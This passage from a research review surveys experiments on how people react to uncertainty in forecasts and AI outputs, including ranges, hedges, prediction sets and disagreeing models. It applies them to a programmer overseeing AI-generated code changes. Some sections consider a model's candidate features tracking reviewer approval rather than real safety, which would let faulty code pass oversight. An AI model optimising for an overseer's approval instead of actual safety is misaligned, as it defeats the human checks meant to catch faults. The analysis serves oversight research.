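
The penalty for giving a range may be smaller when the system also gives a best estimate. In another part of their study, Kerr and colleagues told 2,309 people in Britain either how many people had died of COVID-19 per day in the past week or how many would probably die per day in the coming week. Adding a range to the estimate had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, for either past or future deaths. The experts in the studies by Rude and colleagues gave either a single figure or a range, never both. Giving a range when the answer is knowable may therefore be a problem mainly when there is no best estimate. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after reading a wide range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number.

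The opposing findings may both arise because people prefer as much precision as the subject allows. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* calls this the congruence principle. For example, people expect a precise figure for the chance that an American man will live to a certain age, but would distrust one for the chance of a "substantial drop" in unemployment "in the foreseeable future". If so, a programmer's reaction to a range would depend on how precisely they think anyone could judge the code.

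### Investors and ranges without a best estimate

The clearest evidence on ranges given alone comes from experiments by Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues in *When Do Consumers Favor Overly Precise Information About Investment Returns?* British participants, most with little investment experience, decided how much of an imaginary £5,000 to put into each of several funds. Some funds came with a single figure for expected growth, such as 3%, and others with only a range, such as 1 to 5%. People preferred funds with a single figure and invested more in them, especially when the range was wide or included a loss.

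Warnings didn't remove this preference. In an experiment with 246 people in the paper's supplement, participants invested an average of £2,371 in funds with a single figure and £2,137 in funds with a range. The gap was smaller among people who read that their investment might lose value, but it didn't disappear. Telling participants not to take the expected growth as a guarantee didn't close it either.

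People who invest less in a fund when its forecast is given as a range may believe the forecast and simply dislike the risk. In another experiment, 200 people rated the forecasts' accuracy from 0 to 10. Single figures scored higher than ranges, by 5.90 to 4.89 when the range included a loss and by 5.74 to 5.08 when it didn't. But Batteux and colleagues hadn't defined accuracy, so some people may have taken it to mean precision.

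The preference also seems to depend on seeing both formats. Batteux and colleagues analysed only the first fund each person saw, across 632 decisions from three experiments, and found that the format made no significant difference to the amount invested. A programmer who always receives ranges may therefore not be put off by them. The risk is greater when a system gives a single probability for some changes and a range for others, because the programmer may favour the changes with a single number even when they are no safer.

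Making investments seem more predictable didn't strengthen the preference, although the findings of Rude and colleagues suggest that it might. In a study of 300 participants, Batteux and colleagues told some that choosing companies was like rolling dice, because analysts can calculate the odds, and others that it was like playing poker, because they can't. The first group thought returns were much more predictable (3.55 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale), but the gap between single figures and ranges was about the same in both groups. This isn't a clean test of the theory, though, because a dice roll is random even when the odds are known.

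Seeing forecasting errors had a stronger effect than warnings. In one experiment, participants could compare the funds' predicted and actual growth as often as they liked before investing. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Impressed by Numbers* (2020), seeing these discrepancies removed the preference for single figures. Professional experience may work in the same way. In *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts* (2023), sophisticated investors overwhelmingly judged a company's range forecasts to be more informative and credible than its point forecasts. Companies often issued point forecasts even when analysts disagreed widely about them, so these investors had good reason not to treat an exact figure as a sign of certainty.

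A single number can also lose influence once people see it proved wrong. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues gave 1,600 people in Britain inflation forecasts over four stages. At first, single figures kept people's expectations slightly closer to the forecast than did fan charts, which show uncertainty as bands that widen into the future. Forecast errors then significantly weakened the single figures' influence. An overseer would gain this experience slowly. A programmer, for example, learns how a change performs only after approving it, and some faults take months to appear.

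## AI predictions shown with their uncertainty

In the experiments on advice, people followed a best guess slightly more often when it came with an interval, even when the guess was random. If they respond to AI systems the same way, showing an AI's uncertainty could increase over-reliance. Early experiments on this question used small models that predicted a number or chose between a few labels. More recent ones use chatbots, which can express uncertainty in words.

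### A predicted rent with a curve of possible prices

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For each of seven apartments, participants saw the floor area and number of bedrooms and made an estimate. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their answer. One group saw only the prediction, while the other four also saw a curve showing the probability of each price:

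- a narrow bell curve, with a standard deviation of $80
- a wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of $250
- a lopsided curve with a long tail of high prices
- a curve with two separate peaks

The prediction was always the mean of the curve. The mean of a two-peaked curve falls in the gap between the peaks, so participants shown such a curve saw a prediction that was very unlikely according to the curve itself. The average of the three candidate truth features, 0.75, has the same problem.

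On average, final estimates were furthest from the prediction among people who saw no curve and closest among those who saw the narrow bell curve. With the wide and two-peaked curves, estimates were still at least as close to the prediction as with no curve. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty can persuade people to agree with a model.

The evidence for this is weak. Only about 19 people saw each display, and the differences between the five groups were not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). That test also checked only for any difference among the five displays, and did not compare the four curves together with no curve. The size of people's revisions didn't differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.17).

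The experiment also measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy. The researchers treated the model's prediction as the true rent when they awarded bonuses, so participants did best by copying it. Moving an estimate towards the middle of a two-peaked curve isn't clearly a mistake, because the mean gives the smallest expected squared error for someone who knows nothing else. But 67 of the 95 participants had lived in or near Cambridge, and people who have their own knowledge should rely on that knowledge more when a model is less certain.

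### One probability or a range of probabilities

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, measured participants' accuracy directly. Participants read descriptions of people from census, credit or school records and chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail. After each choice, participants learned the right answer. The AI's predictions were right in 76 to 88% of cases, depending on the type of record.

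In the first experiment, 445 people saw no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a single probability. Adding the probability made people more accurate, but the gain was only about a quarter of that from the prediction itself and was barely significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy better when they saw the probability.

Part of the gain could come from the kind of persuasion that McGrath and colleagues suspected, because almost everyone would have done better by agreeing with the AI more often. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw the prediction alone and 7 of the 148 who also saw the probability were more accurate than the AI.

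The second experiment, with 600 people, compared a single probability with a range of probabilities for the same event. To produce the ranges, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each person's data, ran the model on every copy, and took the 95% interval of the resulting probabilities. One display showed only the range, and another used dots to show how the probabilities were spread inside it. People were about equally accurate with both formats (p = 0.60), although Marusich and colleagues had expected the range to help. Response times were also similar, and confidence matched accuracy about equally well with both formats.

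This appears to be the only experiment on AI predictions that measures people's decisions both when they see a single probability and when they see a range. Its results suggest that a range does little harm or good in a simple choice, but the task could easily have hidden an effect. Both kinds of error counted equally, so people only had to judge which answer was more likely than not. Given a range from 0.61 to 0.81, someone who uses the midpoint will estimate 0.71, and someone who puts 60% of the weight on the low end will estimate 0.69. Both estimates are above 0.5, so both people would choose the same answer in this experiment. The programmer, whose threshold is 0.70, would approve the code change at 0.71 but reject it at 0.69.

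Participants also couldn't put off a choice while they investigated, which is the main practical use of a range. The ranges came from one model with slightly varied data, so they expressed imprecision rather than conflict. The researchers also used the correct answers to check the quality of the uncertainty estimates before showing them to anyone, which a developer can't do for code that nobody can check.

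*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a newer experiment that compares a single probability with a bare label. Participants estimated the probability that a white blood cell was of a type called a blast, then saw the AI's answer as either a percentage or a category. As the title indicates, an AI with miscalibrated probabilities can still improve the calibration of people's own estimates. The experiment didn't test probability ranges.

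### Trials of prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that usually gets longer when the model is less certain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such sets with 450 people across three tasks. In one task, people identified an object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds. In the others, they identified the emotion in a Reddit comment or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to.

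For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set of varying length. The researchers made both kinds of list contain the right answer about equally often and told participants how often. The next table gives the gains in accuracy from prediction sets, in standard deviations.

| Task | Possible answers | Average set length | Gain over no help | Gain over three answers |
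|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 10 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

However, no group saw the obvious alternative, the model's single best answer with a probability. Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one answer, which was the model's best answer. In the emotion task, the model's best answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always following it than they did with the sets. The same was true in the name task but not in the object task, where all three groups beat the model.

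Cresswell and colleagues mention an earlier trial that compared prediction sets with single answers, but its experimenters chose images to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong. In 2025, Hullman and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear account of how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

A prediction set can also pass on a model's weaknesses. When the model was poor at recognising a certain kind of object, such as batteries or buckets, people tended to do worse with its sets than without them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) describes a further trial with 600 participants and concludes that the sets can affect some groups differently from others.

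A shortlist also helps only when there are many possible answers. If a code change can only be labeled safe or unsafe, a programmer who sees both labels on the shortlist learns only that the model is uncertain.

### Hedged answers from chatbots

The wording of a chatbot's answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with many different opening phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's".

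Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges in AI answers improve decisions. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes–no questions about medicine. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine, four of which were correct. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but…"). Everyone could search the web.

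| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Searched the web (self-reported) | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly.

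The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges can't have helped by marking the wrong answers. People in the first-person group were about as accurate when an answer had a hedge (75.7%) as when it didn't (73.6%). The hedges seem to have made them warier of the AI in general, which was useful because the AI was wrong half the time. Even so, they did no better than people who had no AI. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same wariness could have lowered their accuracy.

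The group with impersonal hedges is a clearer case of hedging that lowered acceptance without improving decisions. These participants agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, but their accuracy was about the same for both (69.4% and 70.3%).

UC Irvine (2025) reported that adding uncertainty phrasing to a chatbot's answers can help people judge how accurate they are. But the hedges that chatbots produce without prompting are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. Hedging scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from right ones, while guessing would score 0.5. About three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so an overseer who checked only hedged answers would miss them.

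### Where the hedges fall

The 2024 experiment placed hedges at random, so it did not show how much people would gain from well-placed ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. In each game, a person described a puzzle piece and an AI had to pick it out from 24 pieces, many of which looked alike. The 210 participants took the describer's role and judged the AI's moves. They could accept a move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction.

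Only about 36% of the moves were correct. The last column of the next table uses this figure to combine the other two columns into the share of decisions that were right, meaning that a correct move was accepted or a wrong move was not.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| The message and a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
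| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description expressed no uncertainty, but it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges on wrong moves reduced it by about another 21 points. The hedges appeared on roughly half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones, so the researchers had to know which moves were wrong to place them.

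For the more realistic hedges, the researchers asked the model to give a probability for each piece, and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so a hedge was little help in spotting a wrong move. Even so, people accepted only 49% of correct moves that had these hedges, compared with 87% for the same moves without hedges. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good, although people's decisions weren't significantly worse than with the description alone.

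The moves in the recordings came from GPT-4.1, now an old model, but the researchers found similar problems when they tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The models' uncertainty rose when instructions were vague, but barely rose when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, even though errors increased from 19% to 50%. The models tended to put most of their probability on one lookalike instead of dividing it among several pieces.

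A range from candidate truth features would have to meet the same standard. Warning the programmer whenever the range is wide will help only if wide ranges are more common when the system's best estimate is misleading. If the range is also wide for many sound estimates, the programmer may start to reject safe changes.

Even a well-placed warning may not help someone who can't do better than the AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people accepted more recommendations with high confidence scores than with low ones, but their decisions were no better. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. A programmer who can't judge the code would therefore need a way to act on a warning, such as an audit.

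### Uncertainty and outside checks

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that hedges prompt people to check an AI's answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the rest. But the differences between whole groups weren't significant. People with any version of the AI also searched far less than those without it.

A newer experiment suggests that some displays of uncertainty can reduce checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people in the United States similar medical questions and recorded their clicks and searches. Every group saw the same chatbot answers, half of which were right, but the uncertainty appeared at different levels of detail:

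- The answer-level display had one percentage for the whole response.
- The relation-level display was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.
- The word-level display had red shading behind each word, which was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
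|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Per answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Per relation | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Per word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The relation-level diagram most clearly reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on a source for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty display. They searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2%. The other two displays didn't significantly reduce either behaviour. One participant who saw the diagram said they didn't need to verify anything because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

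The remaining checks were better targeted. People who saw the diagram searched the web for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group that saw no uncertainty had no significant difference between the two rates. This targeting may be why less checking didn't lead to more mistakes. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

Word-level shading significantly increased agreement with the AI but not accuracy, and it didn't significantly change people's confidence in their own answers. A word's probability mainly reflects how predictable the word was, so lightly shaded text may look reliable even when the statement is false.

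The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the shading came from word probabilities, the percentages came from the model's own estimates, and the diagram presented arguments as well as uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this design because each level normally requires its own method. The experiment still gives developers a reason to be careful with a full list of candidate truth features. If the list includes notes on what each candidate might be tracking, a programmer could mistake it for a completed audit.

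### Displays that people like

Participants mostly commented positively on the answer-level and relation-level displays, although neither display made people more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people which display they prefer.

Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, surveyed 42 nurses about a system that uses motion and door sensors to detect infections in older people. The nurses rated plots of a single prediction, a wide probability range from a simple method (average width 0.60), and a narrow range from a form of conformal prediction (average width 0.20). Opinions of the single prediction were mixed. The nurses mostly disliked the wide range but found the narrow one clear, trustworthy and useful.

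These ratings can't show which display would lead to better care, because the nurses didn't use the plots to make decisions that anyone could check. They may have preferred a narrow range because it looks more expert, as people often do with forecasts. One nurse wrote that a smaller range would make the system more appealing as a diagnostic tool. The wide ranges were also less practical, because the system displayed "I don't know" in 73% of cases with them, compared with 22% with the narrow ones. It did this when a range crossed 0.5 without strong support for either side.

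The narrow range also conveys less about the patient than it seems to. The published formula builds it around 0.75 if the model's probability of infection is at least 0.5, and around 0.25 otherwise, so a patient with a probability of 0.51 would get the same range as one with 0.99. A nurse could hardly notice this from a few sample plots, but it could matter a great deal when deciding whether to order a test.

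## Several AI models shown disagreeing

Most displays in those experiments showed a single model's uncertainty. Candidate truth features are more like several models that pass the same tests and then give different answers. Machine-learning researchers have measured how much such answers can differ, and psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people react when AI sources disagree.

### Equally accurate models with different answers

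Suppose a hospital trains a model to estimate each patient's risk of a disease. Other models may fit the same data almost as well and still give some patients very different risks. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, measure this with the viable prediction range. They start with the best-fitting model, g₀, and choose an error measure M and a small tolerance ε. Any model g of the same type counts as a competing model if

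M(g) ≤ M(g₀) + ε

A patient's viable prediction range runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any competing model gives that patient. In a small example with 400 invented cases, two models have almost the same error (0.41 and 0.42) and give the same yes–no answer in every case. But for one case, the first model estimates the risk at 9.3% and the second at 40.0%.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues then computed the ranges for seven real datasets using logistic regression, a simple model that converts a weighted sum into a probability. Every person's range had some width. The next table shows how many people's risk estimates could differ from the best model's estimate by at least 20 percentage points, with a tolerance of 1%.

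| Predicted outcome | Share moved by at least one competing model | Largest share moved by any single competing model |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The two columns differ so much because the extreme values for different people come from different models. If one model can move at most 1.2% of the sleep apnea estimates, it takes about 80 models to move 95.8% of them. A doctor who used the top of every patient's range would therefore be more pessimistic than any single competing model. Worst-case reports have the same problem on a smaller scale. The lowest number may come from different candidate truth features for different code changes, so the reports together can be more pessimistic than any single candidate's estimates.

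The averages also hide differences between groups. In the rearrest data, the estimates for 98% of Hispanic people could move by 20 points, compared with 49% of white people and 39% of African Americans.

Researchers can check a competing model's accuracy against known outcomes, but they have no such record of accuracy for candidate truth features on hard cases. They therefore have no clear way to set a tolerance or decide which candidates belong in the range.

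Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that users who know the models conflict about a case could refuse to rely on a prediction or pass the case to an expert. This assumes that people respond sensibly to the conflict.

### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdicts, 15 of which were correct. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw another person's verdict on each review. Depending on the group, these second opinions agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

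Second opinions reduced over-reliance in all three groups, with the largest reduction in the group where they disagreed with the AI most often. But they also increased under-reliance, which is rejecting the AI when it is right. Accuracy didn't change significantly. The regression results imply the following rates for a typical participant and review when second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI.

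| Second opinion | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A disagreement made people reject right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. At these rates, showing the disagreement would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 45% of the cases where the two disagreed. The candidate at 0.40 would have to meet a similar standard. If it often gives low probabilities to safe code, showing its estimate to the programmer could do more harm than good.

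Agreement, by contrast, didn't make people follow the AI more. They may already have trusted it so much that there was little room for an increase, or occasional disagreements may have made them more critical in general.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues described the second opinions as coming either from another person or from an AI model trained with a different algorithm. The label made no significant difference to reliance. All four versions increased under-reliance, and two of them lowered accuracy compared with having no second opinion. However, all the opinions actually came from people, so the results might differ with a real second AI, which could make different mistakes.

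In a third experiment, with 336 people, a control group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other participants could request a second opinion. Across everyone who had this option, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, as before. Among people who made at least one request, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This somewhat supports letting a programmer open the full list of candidates on request, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't.

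### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. The AIs were small decision trees, each correct on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and a language model put their reasons into words. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice.

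With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for predictions about income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for predictions about dating. The number of AIs had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending. Five AIs weren't significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect on reliance than panel size did. The next table covers the groups with three AIs.

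| Task | Changed their answer to match the majority: all agreed | Two against one | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: all agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. But when a unanimous panel was wrong about someone's income, people who had started with the right answer gave it up about four times in five. Having just one AI disagree with the others made them much more likely to keep it.

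With five AIs, one dissenter significantly reduced switching on the reoffending task (from 67% to 38%) and the dating task (from 65% to 42%), but not on the income task. When the panel split three to two, the advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task, and confidence fell on two of the three. Tsuchiya and Baba think a near-even split confused people.

Another explanation is that close splits contain little information. If the AIs make independent errors, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, then opposing votes cancel out. A majority of three to two or two to one is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI, while a unanimous panel of three is right 93% of the time. By the same reasoning, two candidates above the programmer's threshold and one below it would be no stronger evidence than a single candidate, even if their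 errors were independent. The lack of information in close splits can't be the whole explanation, though, because advice from panels that split two to one did improve accuracy.

It is hard to tell whether people followed the majority because they felt pressure to conform or because they thought it was more likely to be right. Some participants described feeling pressure, while others said they treated the panel as a vote. Only one of the six groups with several AIs showed a significant relationship between how much pressure people reported and how often they switched. In a further study with 88 participants, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone didn't significantly change accuracy or reliance.

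### Disagreement inside one system

The candidates all come from one model, so an experiment with the parts of a single system is a closer comparison. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI, GPT-5.1, made three judgments of each car, one from the photographs, one from the written specifications, and one from both. Everyone saw the judgment based on both, and half of the participants also saw the other two. Some people in each half also received explanations.

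Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

| Partial verdicts | Combined verdict | Followed it, partial verdicts hidden | Followed it, partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Wrong | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed | Right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Wrong | 53.8% | 53.3% |

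Visible agreement made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. Visible disagreement made almost no difference.

There is only weak evidence for Mishra and colleagues' suggestion that the disagreement contained a useful warning that people failed to use. By design, the combined verdict was just as likely to be right when the partial verdicts disagreed as when they agreed, so ignoring the disagreement was not a mistake. They base the suggestion on the finding that people rejected wrong verdicts more often when the partial ones disagreed, even when people couldn't see the disagreement. Those cars may have had more obvious problems with their prices. There were also only eight wrong verdicts of each kind, and the difference between the two sets of cars wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.086).

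The stronger finding is that people were reassured when the verdicts agreed but did not treat disagreement as a warning. This may be because nobody told them what a disagreement meant. Each explanation covered only its own verdict, not why the two differed. The verdicts based on photographs also tended to be that prices were reasonable, so people may have learned to discount them. The experiment didn't record whether participants looked at the partial verdicts.

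These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose participants reacted to disagreement but not to agreement. But participants judging film reviews had to choose between the AI's verdict and a second opinion, whereas the car system gave one verdict that combined both kinds of evidence, so people could assume it had settled the conflict. If so, a programmer who sees "0.75" above the three candidates might ignore the candidate at 0.40, while one who sees only the candidates might take it more seriously.

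People who saw both the partial verdicts and the explanations were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the combined verdict. They were more accurate because they accepted more of the right verdicts, although they rejected fewer of the wrong ones (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). At these acceptance rates, the fuller display would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

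### Reasons for and against

In an experiment reported in *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), showing participants a second model's reasons reduced over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence that adding each model's reasons to a simple signal of disagreement could increase over-reliance, but it doesn't show this, because none of its participants saw a signal of disagreement without reasons.

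In one study, 178 participants tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Two models disagreed about all 20 reviews, and the main model was wrong about eight. Participants who saw only the main model's verdict, with the supporting words highlighted, followed it on 60.6% of the reviews it got wrong. The rate was 49.1% among those who also saw the second model's opposite verdict and its highlighted words. When the main model alone highlighted evidence for both sides, the rate barely changed (59.5%), so participants seem to have responded to the second model's disagreement and not just to the extra information.

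Accuracy was not significantly different with the dissent (57.6%) than without it (59.3%). These averages imply that people followed the main model's right verdicts about 62% of the time with the dissent, down from about 73% without it, nearly as large a drop as for its wrong verdicts. The dissent seems to have made people ignore the main model in general. In a later comparison, Reingold and colleagues found that people who saw the dissent agreed with the main model about as often as people who had no AI.

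When there are only two possible answers, a dissenting model is right whenever the main one is wrong, but with more options both can be wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that contrasting the AI's choice with an alternative did not reduce over-reliance. This is likely because the alternative was even worse when the AI's choice was wrong.

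Researchers can also easily produce a model that disagrees. Reingold and colleagues retrained a model on 320 hotel reviews plus one review with its label reversed. The new model disagreed with the original about that review 91% of the time, and was still right about 84% of the test reviews. The existence of a competent model that disagrees is therefore little evidence that a verdict is wrong. The disagreement is stronger evidence if researchers chose the model before they looked at the case. The ends of a viable prediction range deserve the same caution, because researchers find them by searching for the models that give the most extreme answers for each person.

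### When several candidates share an error

If three models are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78% of the time. With five models, this rises to 84%. The gain disappears if the models make the same errors. If two of the three always give the same answer, they form the majority and the third never affects the result.

This could easily happen with candidate truth features. The candidates at 0.95 and 0.90 might both track whether a human reviewer would approve the code, while the one at 0.40 tracks whether it is safe. If a reviewer would overlook a fault, the first two candidates would then both be wrong. Suppose that, on code this difficult, reviewers are right 60% of the time, the third candidate is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If safe and unsafe changes are equally common, the table shows how often each kind of change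 would produce two votes for "safe" and one for "unsafe".

| The change is | Reviewers' verdict is "safe" | Third candidate's verdict is "unsafe" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 40% | 90% | 36% |

A change with these votes is six times as likely to be unsafe as safe, although the majority favours approval. A programmer who instead assumed that the three candidates were independent and each right 80% of the time would infer from the same votes an 80% chance that the change is safe.

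People seem poor at making this correction themselves. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which agreement among dependent sources swayed people as if each source had reached its view separately, even when the instructions warned them to count only separate evidence. The partial verdicts on the used cars are also dependent, because the same model produced both and may have made the same mistake twice.

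Researchers could group candidates that nearly always agree and give each group one vote. This would stop near-copies from outvoting the rest, but it would not identify the truthful group. Truthful candidates also agree with each other, so agreement alone can't show whether a group is right or shares a mistake.

A bank's records of code changes that reviewers approved but that later proved faulty could help more. A candidate that called most of these changes safe before the faults came to light is probably tracking the reviewers' judgments. The test covers only faults that someone eventually found, but it would give the programmer a reason other than a vote count to trust one candidate over another.

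If all three candidates track the reviewers, they will usually agree, and the system will report a narrow range such as 0.90 to 0.95. A rule that triggers an audit only when the range crosses 0.70 would then let the change through without an audit. In the experiments with panels and used cars, people were most willing to give up their own judgement when the AI sources all agreed, which suggests that the programmer would be unlikely to object.
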